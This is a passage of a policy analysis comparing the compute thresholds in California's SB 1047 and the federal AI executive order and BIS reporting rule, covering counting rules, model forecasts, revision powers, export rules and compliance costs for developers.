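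The broad count also has problems. A company's general research may help several later models, and there is no obvious way to divide its compute among them. A developer that buys access to another company's model cannot know exactly how much compute its queries used. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates in such cases but require an itemised report to support them. They would also exclude most openly available resources and any work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing does not push a developer over the threshold. These exclusions are sensible, but two agencies could also differ on each of them.

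SB 53 leaves some doubt about how it treats a company that modifies someone else's model. Its compute total includes "the original training run", which suggests that a brief fine-tune of a very large open-weight model produces another frontier model. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, at least the threshold amount of compute to train the model, so a company that did only the fine-tuning probably has no duties. The executive order left a similar question open and had no such definition to help answer it.

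The timing of the count also matters. Suppose a developer plans a run of 9×10^25 operations and later decides to add reinforcement learning worth another 2×10^25. If both stages count, the model crosses 10^26 long after training began, but SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol by the start of training. The bill did not specify what the developer should do then. The BIS proposal (Federal Register, 2024) handled changing plans more easily because it called for quarterly reports that looked six months ahead. But if BIS tested each run separately, this developer would have had nothing to report.

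### How many models are above 10^26

Foley & Lardner correctly predicted in July 2024 that models would pass 10^26 within a year. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research organisation Epoch AI, identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset to do so. Kumar and Manning counted two publicly available models above 10^26 and about 30 above 10^25 by April 2025. The table below gives their forecasts for later years. Each cell shows the median number of models released by the end of that year, with the 90 per cent prediction interval in brackets.

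| Training compute | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| More than 10^27 operations | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

Kumar and Manning started with the world's total compute for AI, which they assumed would grow by a median of 4.1 times a year. They allotted 40 per cent of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with varied assumptions to produce the intervals.

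The researchers tested the method by using it to estimate how many models exceeded lower thresholds in 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within their intervals. This test provides limited support because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. The method also estimated that there would be 23 models above 10^25 by the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. That is better evidence, although the researchers fixed the size of the year's largest model in advance.

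Growth in hardware since then fits their more cautious assumption. They averaged two growth rates, 3.4 and 6.3 times a year, and gave the lower one three times the weight. They based the lower rate on the assumptions that the stock of AI computing power grows 2.25 times a year and that AI work takes a rising share of it. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Sales can grow at a different rate from the total stock, but the comparison gives little support to the higher rate.

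Epoch AI's own forecast is similar, projecting about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. It estimates how much compute the largest cluster can supply from the cluster's cost, then samples models of different sizes based on the historical pattern. Its conservative scenario has about 10 such models by 2027, and its aggressive scenario has about 80. These are alternative scenarios rather than a statistical interval like Kumar and Manning's. Both forecasts also rely on Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data.

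Neither forecast is a count of the models that a particular law would cover. Both include models from around the world, including some that would never be subject to American law. Epoch AI also counts a model and its later versions as one if they share a pre-training run, as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 do, whereas SB 1047 would have treated a sufficiently large fine-tune as a new covered model.

Growth in model size would have increased the number of models affected by any gap that cheaper compute opened between the two definitions. It would not have created a gap by itself, since a model trained with 10^28 operations would be above both thresholds at any plausible price. Kumar and Manning's median estimates for the end of 2028 put 81 models above 10^26 operations and 27 above 10^27, so about 54, or two-thirds, would lie between the two. The cost floor might have removed those models from California's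 coverage if compute became cheap enough. At autumn 2026 prices, it would have removed few of them, mainly those just above 10^26 that developers trained with 8-bit numbers on older chips.

Outsiders would have had trouble checking any of this because developers of closed models have largely stopped disclosing training compute, and most of the leading models of 2026 have no official figure. To find large models without published figures, Epoch AI has looked at which companies have enough hardware and which models match the benchmark scores of models known to be large. High scores are weaker evidence of size than they used to be. Epoch AI has estimated, for example, that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5.

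## Working out who could change each threshold, and to what effect

Prices and counting rules could have made the two definitions diverge without any official deciding to change them. The Secretary of Commerce could also have changed almost any part of the federal test whenever Commerce saw a need, while GovOps had to act every year but could change only two numbers in the state definition.

### Commerce's power

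In section 4.2(b) of the order, the White House directed the Secretary of Commerce to "define, and thereafter update as needed on a regular basis" the technical conditions for reporting. The order's own numbers, including the 10^26 threshold that California copied, applied only until the Secretary had defined those conditions.

The Secretary of Commerce had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before changing the threshold, but did not need their consent. The order set no upper or lower limit on a new threshold and no test it had to pass. Commerce could have raised or lowered the threshold, or replaced compute with another technical measure, such as a benchmark score.

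The order set no deadline for the first definition, but it required reporting to start within 90 days. BIS met that deadline by sending companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, as it later explained in the Federal Register.

Section 4.2(c) of the order contained a second threshold of 10^26 operations, for a planned rule that would have made American cloud providers report foreign customers who trained large models. This threshold applied only to models trained on a very fast cluster in a single data centre. The Secretary could revise it "as necessary and appropriate" and was not required to consult anyone. Its legal basis was the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, not the Defense Production Act. Commerce could therefore have ended up with two different federal thresholds even without a California bill.

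### GovOps's power

The enrolled text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), required GovOps to issue yearly regulations, the first by 1 January 2027, updating the compute thresholds for newly trained models and for fine-tuned models. The updated definition had to reflect the state of the technology, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. It also had to apply to models that pose a significant risk of critical harm, an aim the order did not set for Commerce.

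The bill did not make clear whether GovOps could keep a threshold it still thought right. It required GovOps to "update" both numbers each year, which on a strict reading means changing them. But the update was meant to keep the definition accurate, so a regulation confirming 10^26 would probably have been enough.

The Board of Frontier Models could have refused to approve the regulations, but the bill gave it no power to substitute its own threshold. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, subject to Senate confirmation, and the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would each have appointed two. Each could have removed its own appointees at will, so a governor who disagreed with the board's refusal could have replaced a majority of its members if the Senate confirmed the new ones.

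If GovOps missed the first deadline, the thresholds of 10^26 and 3×10^25 would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation. This rule was meant to prevent a gap in coverage, but it could have left one, because an adopted regulation could not take effect without the board's approval. If GovOps had adopted a regulation in December 2026 and the board had rejected it in January, the bill, read literally, would have ended the old thresholds with nothing to replace them. A court would probably have avoided that result by treating a rejected regulation as never adopted. The bill had no rule for a missed deadline in later years, but the previous regulation would presumably have stayed in force.

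The dollar amounts were out of GovOps's reach, as was the bill's definition of a computing cluster.

Earlier versions of SB 1047, including the text of 3 July, would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, and given it the job of updating the thresholds. Under the July text, developers would also have sent the Division their yearly certificates of compliance. The August amendments removed the Division, gave its rulemaking to GovOps and redirected the compliance statements to the Attorney General.

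Under the August change, GovOps would have had to set compute thresholds, but the bill gave it no right to see how much compute developers had used. Even the statements sent to the Attorney General did not have to include that figure. BIS could have asked developers for it, but the Defense Production Act bars disclosure of such information unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. GovOps would have depended on outside estimates and whatever developers chose to tell it.

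### How much weight the federal threshold carried

In developing its regulations, GovOps had to take three things into account:

- the compute used to train covered models found reasonably likely to cause or materially enable a critical harm;
- "similar thresholds used in federal law, guidance, or regulations" for models with reasonable risks of such harm;
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government entities.

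The first factor would have done little to help GovOps decide whether to lower the threshold. It concerned only covered models, and every newly trained covered model would at first have exceeded 10^26 operations. Any evidence that a model trained with 5×10^25 operations was dangerous would have had to come from another source, such as the scientific literature.

The duty to take federal thresholds into account was weaker than a duty to match them. The same section of the bill used stricter wording for GovOps's regulations on yearly audits and its guidance to developers on preventing critical harms. These had to "be consistent with" guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, both part of the Commerce Department. Courts usually assume that a legislature means different things by different phrases in the same section. GovOps could therefore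 have chosen a different threshold from Commerce's, as long as it genuinely considered the federal one.

It is sensible to treat audits more strictly because a developer might be unable to comply if state and federal bodies gave conflicting instructions on how to run a safety test. Different thresholds do not conflict in that way, since a developer above both can comply with both laws.

The weaker duty might still have kept the two thresholds aligned for some time. GovOps would have had to defend its numbers to the board every year, and a number that matched the federal one would have been easy to defend. This would have been harder if federal agencies disagreed among themselves. Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports of AI* notes that BIS's 10^26 matched the highest threshold the Treasury was then considering for its outbound investment programme, which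 implies that the Treasury was also considering lower ones. GovOps could have had to choose which federal threshold to take into account most.

### What BIS proposed in September 2024

BIS released its proposed reporting rule on 9 September 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development of Advanced* (2024). The Federal Register published it on 11 September as document 2024-20529, while SB 1047 was awaiting Newsom's decision. The proposal, Commerce's only proposed update of the technical conditions, kept the general threshold at 10^26 operations, the same number SB 1047 used.

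BIS's proposed rule gave more detail than the order on how to count operations. Most of the arithmetic in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total, and BIS would have counted each such step as two operations. Counting it as one would have halved a developer's total, for example from 1.6×10^26 to 8×10^25. SB 1047 had no rule on this, but BIS described its own as the industry convention, so a developer would have struggled to defend the lower figure in California.

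BIS also defined training, which neither the order nor SB 1047 did. Training meant "any process by which an AI model learns from data using computing power", including pre-training and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The definition leaves unclear whether BIS would have added the compute used for reinforcement learning to the compute used for pre-training.

The proposed rule dropped the order's biological threshold of 10^23 operations, and BIS planned to deal with those models in "a separate survey". The order's interim numbers applied only until Commerce defined its own conditions, so once BIS had issued a final rule, the duty to report small biological models would probably have depended on that survey alone. The main rule would still have covered biological models trained with more than 10^26 operations, because it applied to any AI model above that threshold.

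BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models or clusters, and that they would spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on reporting, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The range is oddly wide for an agency that had already surveyed the industry. It may be wide because the largest training runs were near the threshold, which BIS said was still above "all or virtually all models in use".

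The proposal is also the best available evidence of which way Commerce would have moved. BIS expected more companies to cross the thresholds as the technology advanced, but added that future updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities over time". An update could do that only by making the test harder to meet, most obviously by raising the compute threshold.

BIS seems to have been thinking partly about how many companies would have to file reports, whereas GovOps had to consider which models posed a significant risk. If models trained with 3×10^26 operations had become common but remained dangerous, Commerce could have had good reason to raise its threshold and GovOps good reason to keep its own. These different aims are a better reason to expect the thresholds to diverge than the fact that each could be revised.

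Commerce might not have updated the thresholds often. More than ten months passed between the order and the proposed rule, which left the main threshold unchanged. One slow rulemaking is weak evidence, especially as BIS had to design the whole reporting system at the same time. Later updates would have been simpler, although each would have required BIS to amend a published regulation.

### The cluster definitions

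The proposal would have changed the federal definition of a large computing cluster more than the definition of a model. The table compares the order's interim version, the proposal and SB 1047.

| | Order 14110 (interim) | BIS proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networking speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second | Over 100 gigabits per second |
| Theoretical maximum speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" | At least 10^20 |
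| Machines in a single data centre | Required | Not required | Not required |

Networking speed is how quickly the machines in a cluster can exchange data, which they must do constantly when they train one model together. A cluster with links of 200 gigabits per second could have met SB 1047's definition but would not have met BIS's. GovOps could not have fixed this mismatch, because it had power to change only the two compute thresholds for models. Either the legislature would have had to amend the bill or Commerce would have had to reverse its change.

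The mismatch in networking speed would probably have affected few clusters. Reaching 10^20 operations per second with 8-bit numbers takes roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and companies building clusters that large usually connect the chips at 400 gigabits per second or more. Older clusters with slower links would have needed far more chips to reach the computing-speed threshold.

The words "without sparsity" could have mattered more. Some chips run about twice as fast when many of a model's weights are zero, because they can skip part of the arithmetic, and manufacturers often advertise this higher speed. A cluster of 30,000 H100s can perform about 6×10^19 8-bit operations per second without this feature and about 1.2×10^20 with it. BIS would have used the lower figure and left the cluster out. SB 1047 referred only to "theoretical maximum computing capacity", so California could have used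 the higher figure and included it.

The BIS proposal would have brought the federal and state definitions closer together by dropping the order's location condition. The order's interim test covered only machines in a single data centre, a condition that SB 1047 never had. A fast enough cluster spread over two linked data centres would have met the definitions in both the proposal and the bill.

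GovOps could not redefine a cluster, but it could have changed how often operators had to check on their customers by changing the compute threshold for covered models. The duty to check depended on whether a customer used enough compute to train such a model.

### Four ways the thresholds could have moved

The next table shows how four changes would have affected newly trained general-purpose models. Because the cost floor could raise the effective state threshold above the state's compute threshold, the table gives the effective threshold at two prices per 10^18 operations, Clark's lower estimate of 70 cents in 2024 and Nebius's price of $2.62 on a B200 in October 2026. It ignores inflation.

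| Change | Federal threshold | State compute threshold | Effective state threshold at 70 cents | Effective state threshold at $2.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce lowers its threshold and GovOps follows | 10^25 | 10^25 | 1.4×10^26 | 3.8×10^25 |
| Commerce raises its threshold and GovOps does not follow | 10^27 | 10^26 | 1.4×10^26 | 10^26 |
| GovOps raises its threshold and Commerce does not follow | 10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 | 5×10^26 |
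| The federal threshold disappears | None | 10^26 | 1.4×10^26 | 10^26 |

**Commerce lowers its threshold to 10^25.** GovOps could have adopted the same number, but the cost floor would have kept it from covering all the same models. At 70 cents per 10^18 operations, its regulation would have had no effect on newly trained models, because the cost floor already kept the effective threshold at 1.4×10^26. At $2.62, the regulation would have lowered the effective threshold only to 3.8×10^25. A model trained with 2×10^25 operations would have cost $52 million at that price, so its developer would have had to report to Commerce but would have had no obligations to California. For the state to cover every model above 10^25, compute would have had to cost $10 per 10^18 operations, almost four times the higher price in the table.

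GovOps would have had a similar problem with fine-tuning. If it had lowered the threshold for new models to 10^25 operations and left the fine-tuning threshold at 3×10^25, a company could have used more compute to fine-tune a covered model than another company used to train one from scratch, without becoming the developer of a new covered model. GovOps could have lowered both thresholds, but the $10 million floor would still have excluded fine-tuning that used less than 1.4×10^25 operations at 70 cents per 10^18 operations, or less than 3.8×10^24 at $2.62.

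Judging by Kumar and Manning's counts, a lower federal threshold would have covered many more models. That was the least likely of the changes Commerce might have chosen, given BIS's remark about limiting the number of companies.

If Commerce had raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, for $210 million at the lower price, would have dropped out of the federal definition, but its developer would have kept all its state duties. Kumar and Manning's forecasts place about 54 models between the two thresholds by the end of 2028. The developers of those models would have been subject only to SB 1047, the heavier of the two laws. SB 1047 gave way only to federal law that preempted it, and it is not obvious that a rule about who must send reports to BIS would have done that.

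GovOps could have matched any increase in Commerce's threshold, since the cost floor limited only reductions, but it might have taken months to do so. If Commerce had changed its threshold in March 2027, just after the first state regulation, the next state regulation would not have been due until January 2028. Under BIS's proposal, a company that had notified the agency of a large training run had to file quarterly statements for the next seven quarters, even if it had nothing further to report. Unless BIS changed that rule too, a company that no longer met the federal threshold would still have had to finish those filings.

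If GovOps had raised its own threshold to 5×10^26, the developer of the $210 million model would have lost its state duties and kept only the federal report. Commerce had no duty to respond, and the formal link between the two thresholds ran only from the federal one to the state one. The order directed agencies to take into account, where feasible, the views of industry, academics, civil society, labour unions and foreign allies, but it did not mention the states. BIS's proposal did not mention California and stated that it had no "federalism implications". Such statements are routine in federal rules, so this one is only weak evidence of what BIS thought about state law.

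GovOps could also have lowered its threshold on its own, but the effect would have depended on computing prices. A model trained with 6×10^25 operations costs $42 million at the 2024 price of 70 cents and $157 million at the 2026 price of $2.62. If GovOps had set the threshold at 5×10^25, its regulation would have covered that model only at the 2026 price. The federal definition would have excluded it at either price.

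The bill had no transition rule for existing models if GovOps changed the threshold, and from 2027 it defined a covered model by whatever number GovOps had set. If GovOps raised the threshold, a model already on the market could apparently lose its covered status, and its developer would no longer have had to arrange yearly audits. If GovOps lowered it, a finished model could become covered when it was too late for its developer to adopt a safety protocol before training.

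**The federal threshold disappears.** Developers would have stopped reporting to Commerce, but their duties to California would have stayed the same because SB 1047 stated its own number instead of referring to the order's. GovOps would still have had to issue its regulations, with one fewer federal threshold to take into account, but it could not have restored the match because there would have been no federal number left to match.

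### The revocation of the order

The fourth change occurred on the federal side when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended Commerce's duty to define and update the technical conditions, along with the interim threshold of 10^26. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, the federal threshold would have ended almost two years before the first state regulation was due.

The revocation also removed the main purpose of BIS's proposal. The comment period had closed on 11 October 2024, but BIS issued no final rule in the three months before the revocation. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not finalised in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which is based on a copy from November 2024.

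BIS could probably have surveyed AI companies again after Trump revoked Order 14110. Its proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to Commerce, and the revocation left both in place. But Order 14110 no longer required BIS to ask about models above 10^26 operations.

### The export rule and its separate threshold

One federal threshold of 10^26 outlasted Executive Order 14110 because it rested on export-control law. It was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a BIS export rule that took effect a week before the order was revoked. The U.S. Department of Commerce gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule.

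The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose developer does not publish them) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would generally have refused these licences, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, though the rule exempted many exports by companies based in the United States and allied countries. The rule, as reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, also listed warning signs for cloud providers, including helping certain foreign-based companies to train such a model.

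Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* points out that Order 14110 had used the same proxy for a model's capabilities. The export threshold, however, could change in its own way. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says that 10^26 would apply "initially" and that the rule exempted closed models less powerful than the most advanced open-weight model, even if they exceeded 10^26. Blocking the export of a closed model would achieve little if anyone could download a better one.

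The exemption would have raised the threshold without a new regulation. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that BIS treated training compute as a reasonable proxy for performance. If BIS also used compute to decide which model was more powerful, the effective export threshold would have been the larger of 10^26 operations and the compute used to train the largest open-weight model. Once a company published the weights of a model trained with 3×10^26 operations, closed models trained with 2×10^26 would no longer have needed a licence. A developer could thus have changed the effective federal threshold by publishing a model, much as a fall in cloud prices would have changed the effective state threshold.

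That method would have been awkward for GovOps. The bill told it to consider similar federal thresholds, and a private company, perhaps a foreign one, could have raised the export threshold at any time by releasing a model. A higher threshold would have meant only that equally capable models were already available to everyone, not that the exempt models were safe.

The rule never came into practical use because the Bureau of Industry and Security announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. The Bureau said it would publish a regulation to make this official and issue a replacement later.

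Formally rescinding the framework proved harder. BIS retitled its entry in the government's regulatory agenda "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), but said there that it would rescind only "portions" of the framework (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later. A former official told Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreement within the administration about how to combine global dominance in AI with national security (Freifeld, 2026).

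In March 2026, the export threshold of 10^26 apparently remained in the published regulations even though BIS was not enforcing it. If SB 1047 had been law, GovOps would have been preparing its first update at about that time, and would have had to decide whether a threshold the federal government had disowned but not formally repealed was still "used in federal law".

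## Judging what a mismatch would cost a developer

When one threshold changes and the other does not, a developer has to work out which laws now apply to its model and then carry out the duties those laws impose. Only the work of determining which laws apply comes from the definitions.

For most developers, finding out whether a model was covered would have been the smaller part of the cost of a mismatch. A company has to estimate the operations in a training run anyway, because it needs to know how many chips to book and for how long. That estimate would have been enough to apply the federal definition and half of the state one. SB 1047 also required an average cloud price for the start of training. The company would probably have wanted legal advice on which stages of training to count, and a record showing that its price was reasonable.

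### What each law would have required

The table compares the reporting rule BIS proposed in the Federal Register with the main duties in the enrolled text of California's SB 1047.

| When | BIS proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Notify BIS of any run above the threshold planned for the next six months | Secure the model, build a shutdown capability, adopt a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy |
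| During training | Send a notice each quarter and answer BIS's questions within 30 days | Follow the protocol |
| Before use or release | No separate step | Test for critical harms, keep records that let outsiders repeat the tests, and add safeguards |
| Within 30 days of first use | No separate step | Send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer |
| Every year | Quarterly notices continue | Hire an outside auditor, review the protocol and send a new statement |
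| After a safety incident | No separate deadline | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| After the last large run | Confirm for seven quarters that there is nothing to report | Keep the protocol and audit reports until five years after the model is withdrawn |

BIS's questions would have covered the topics listed in the order. A company would have had 14 days to fill in an incomplete answer and seven to answer follow-up questions. With 15 companies reporting, BIS's estimate of the work comes to about eight weeks of one person's time per company each year.

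Complying with SB 1047 would have taken a developer much more work than complying with Executive Order 14110, and the bill's testing duties would have applied even to a model that a company used only for its own business.

A developer covered by both laws would have had to do everything in the table, but the tests and security measures that California required would also have supplied many of the answers for BIS. The developer could not have sent both governments the same document, because BIS would have kept the developer's answers confidential, while California required a public version of the protocol.

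If only the federal definition applied, the developer would have had to send its notices and answer BIS's questions. If only the state definition applied, it would have had all of SB 1047's duties but no new federal report to file. If neither applied, it would have had little to do except keep its calculation on file and repeat it for the next model, plus send BIS any confirmations still due for an earlier run.

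Section 22608 made the bill's duties cumulative with those under other laws, so answering BIS in full would not have satisfied any duty to California, even when both governments asked about the same test. However, the bill required developers to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which would have made it easier to design one set of tests for both purposes.

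Section 22603(j) lifted the state duties in that section only to the extent that they strictly conflicted with the terms of a federal contract. If a Defense Department contract barred a company from showing certain test results to an outside auditor, for example, the company could have left those results out of the audit for that product. All the state duties would still have applied to the version it sold to the public, even if a federal agency had used the same model first. Because a legal duty to report to BIS is not a contract, the exception would not have helped a developer that merely had to satisfy both governments.

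### A training run that crosses the new year

SB 1047's first duties applied before training began, when a developer could only forecast how much compute training would use. The BIS proposal also covered future activity, but it required a plan, which the developer could correct three months later.

Suppose BIS had finalized its proposal, and GovOps's first regulation was to take effect on 1 January 2027. A company plans a run of 1.1×10^26 operations that will start on 16 November 2026 and last 120 days.

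The federal reporting schedule would have been long but simple. The company would have reported its plan by 15 July 2026, because that notice covered plans up to the following January. It would have sent further notices in October, January and April. If it then trained nothing else of that size, it would have confirmed so each quarter until 15 January 2029.

If California's duties applied, the company needed its protocol, shutdown capability and security measures in place by 16 November. Those take time to prepare, so it would have had to decide months earlier whether it needed them, based on a guess at November's cloud prices. Ignoring inflation, a run of this size reaches the $100 million cost threshold at about 91 cents per 10^18 operations. The run would have cost $288 million at Nebius's October 2026 price of $2.62 on a B200, so the company would have had to prepare. California's duties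 would not have applied at the 70 cents that Jack Clark estimated in 2024, because the run would have cost $77 million.

On New Year's Day the run is a little over a third complete, at about 4.2×10^25 operations. Suppose GovOps raises its compute threshold to 3×10^26 that day. The enrolled bill has no express rule for training already under way or for finished models. It uses compute prices from the start of training, but it does not fix the threshold as of that date.

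The duties not yet due, such as the release tests and the audit, would presumably have lapsed, because the model would no longer meet the definition. The consequences of skipping the safety protocol in November are less clear. The company would probably have failed if it had argued that it never trained a covered model because it had not reached 10^26 operations when the definition changed. A duty that falls due before training can only depend on the compute the developer plans to use.

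A lower threshold would have caused more trouble. Suppose a second company starts a run of 8×10^25 operations on the same day, at a cost of $210 million. Neither law covers the run, so the company has no reason to write a protocol. If GovOps lowers the threshold to 5×10^25 in January, the company is now training a covered model and has already missed the deadline for everything it should have done before training began.

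Courts usually presume that new rules do not apply to past conduct, so a court would probably have excused the missed steps. The court might still have required the company to adopt a protocol at once, or even to pause until it had one. The duties before release would have applied more clearly, because the company had not yet released anything. The yearly audit is harder to predict, since the auditor had to assess compliance with the whole section, including the steps before training.

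The company would have had some warning, because GovOps had to take input from industry and get approval from the Board of Frontier Models. But a developer may commit to chips and a training schedule long before it knows a regulation's final terms.

This problem would arise even without a mismatch. If Commerce had lowered its threshold to 5×10^25 on the same day, the second company would have had just as much trouble with California, but it would only have had to start reporting to BIS at the next quarterly date. The legislature could have solved the state problem without linking the bill to the federal definition, by adding one sentence that held each training run to the threshold in force when it began.

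### The case for expecting fragmentation

Of the 2024 letters, a veto request published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, came closest to objecting to a definition that could change. Eight groups signed it in August, including the R Street Institute, a think tank, and the Bay Area Council, an employers' group. They complained of "broad regulatory uncertainty as to which models are in scope" and called GovOps's power to revise the definition problematic because the bill gave the agency ambiguous guidance.

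The groups gave the price test as an example. Large customers negotiate their own cloud prices, with incentives and discounts for long contracts, so the groups thought an average market price would be "difficult to impossible" to determine. They concluded that developers would be "subject to regulatory whim".

The example does not fit the complaint very well, because GovOps could not change the price test and the developer made the assessment itself. But the groups were right that the market has no single average price, as the conflicting H100 prices of October 2026 show. Their letter does not mention the federal threshold.

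The California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024) also criticized the definition for relying on "computing power and cost rather than capability". But a capability test would have made the timing problem worse, as the Chamber's own "catch-22" complaint about the earlier draft implied.

The full argument that two moving thresholds would fragment compliance has to be built from the texts of SB 1047 and Executive Order 14110. A developer would have had to classify each model twice. It would also have spent every autumn planning the next year's training without knowing GovOps's new threshold, while Commerce could have changed the federal threshold at any time.

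Some developers would also have changed their training plans to stay below the thresholds. While the two laws shared a threshold, a company could have escaped both by cutting a run from 1.1×10^26 operations to 9.5×10^25, a reduction of 14 per cent. If the thresholds had diverged, it would have had to decide which law was worth avoiding, and it would usually have chosen SB 1047, the more expensive one. This weakens the argument a little, because avoiding two sets of duties with one cut gives a developer more reason to stay below a shared threshold.

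The burden would have been lighter for a company that already had a covered model, because it could have adapted its existing protocol and relied on an auditor and staff who knew the rules. A company training its first model of that size would have had to pay for all three at once, perhaps for a model that turned out not to require them.

### The replies

The bill's supporters responded to general complaints about its burden, and some of their responses also apply to changing definitions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out that only the legislature could change the cost floor. This considerably limits the yearly uncertainty. A company training a new model would have had reason to worry about each January's regulation only if it was spending at least $100 million on a single run, and such a company could have afforded a lawyer to track the changes.

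The committee also thought that the required risk assessments broadly matched "procedures these developers already claim to implement". If so, being covered added less cost than the list of duties suggests. This argument is stronger for testing than for audits and signed statements, which expose a company to outside checks that its own promises do not.

Senator Wiener's reply to OpenAI on 21 August 2024, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, said that the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill". He took this as an acknowledgement that safety evaluations and a shutdown capability were "reasonable and implementable". The lack of criticism is weak evidence that OpenAI agreed, since its main argument was that the federal government should regulate instead. But it does suggest that the definition of a covered model was not one of the company's main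 concerns.

Supporters could also have replied that very few companies were involved. That argument was stronger in 2024 than it would have been later, because the forecasts for 2028 included dozens of models between 10^26 and 10^27 operations. Many of those models would have been several times larger than the threshold, but a revision to the threshold could still have changed whether they were covered.

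### Two companies compared

The weight these arguments deserve depends on the size of the model. The next table compares a company that trains a model with 5×10^26 operations to one that uses 1.1×10^26. Unless a row gives another figure, both thresholds are 10^26 operations and compute costs $2.62 per 10^18 operations.

| Situation | 5×10^26 operations | 1.1×10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Both laws | Both laws |
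| Compute costs 70 cents | Both laws | Federal only |
| Commerce raises its threshold to 3×10^26 | Both laws | State only |
| GovOps raises its threshold to 3×10^26 | Both laws | Federal only |
| BIS leaves out reinforcement learning worth 2×10^25, and California counts it | Both laws | State only |

The larger company hardly needs to calculate whether it is covered. It could overestimate its operations by a factor of four and still be above both thresholds, and the price of compute would have to fall to 20 cents before the cost floor mattered. Its burden comes from having to satisfy two governments, and matching definitions would not reduce it. Its classification is secure only while the thresholds stay near 10^26. If one agency raised its threshold to 10^27 and the other did not, the company would be above one threshold and below the other.

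The smaller company's status changes in every row after the first. The case for fragmentation holds for this company, because a modest change in price or a different way of counting determines whether it needs an auditor. Yet each mismatch removes one set of the duties it had in the first row and adds no new ones. The company can no longer know in advance which set it will have.

A developer unsure whether its model was covered could treat it as covered under both definitions. It could first meet the state duties that applied before training (security, the shutdown capability and the protocol), because it could not make those up later. It could leave the audit, the release tests and the signed statement until the model's status was settled. On the federal side, it would only have to send an email and answer a set of questions.

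This approach is sensible, but the legislature added the cost floor partly to spare smaller developers, and a company that prepares for duties it may not have gives up some of that benefit. It might reasonably decide to risk not preparing.

The limits on SB 1047's penalties would have made that risk easier to accept. The bill capped fines at 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or about $29 million and $86 million for the smaller company. The fines applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Without such harm or threat, the Attorney General could still have sought a court order and legal fees from a company that misjudged its status.

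### How developers have handled several laws since

No developer ever had to comply with both SB 1047 and the BIS rule. Since 2025, though, the largest companies have faced several overlapping laws, and they have started using one document for more than one of them.

The clearest example is the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May. It serves as both the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and the public summary of the framework OpenAI maintains under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers models that meet either government's definition. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of California's, so a model between the two may fall under European law alone. OpenAI did not write a separate framework for such models.

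OpenAI managed this by combining the two sets of risks in one framework. The framework uses California's benchmark of more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage, and adds harmful manipulation, which California's definition of catastrophic risk omits. After an incident, OpenAI still has to check which laws require a report and when it is due. It also keeps an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which does not depend on legal compute thresholds.

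Anthropic took a similar approach shortly before SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Companies that haven't yet written a framework can start from the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The template draws mainly on the EU code and also on SB 53, but METR warns that it may not fully comply with them.

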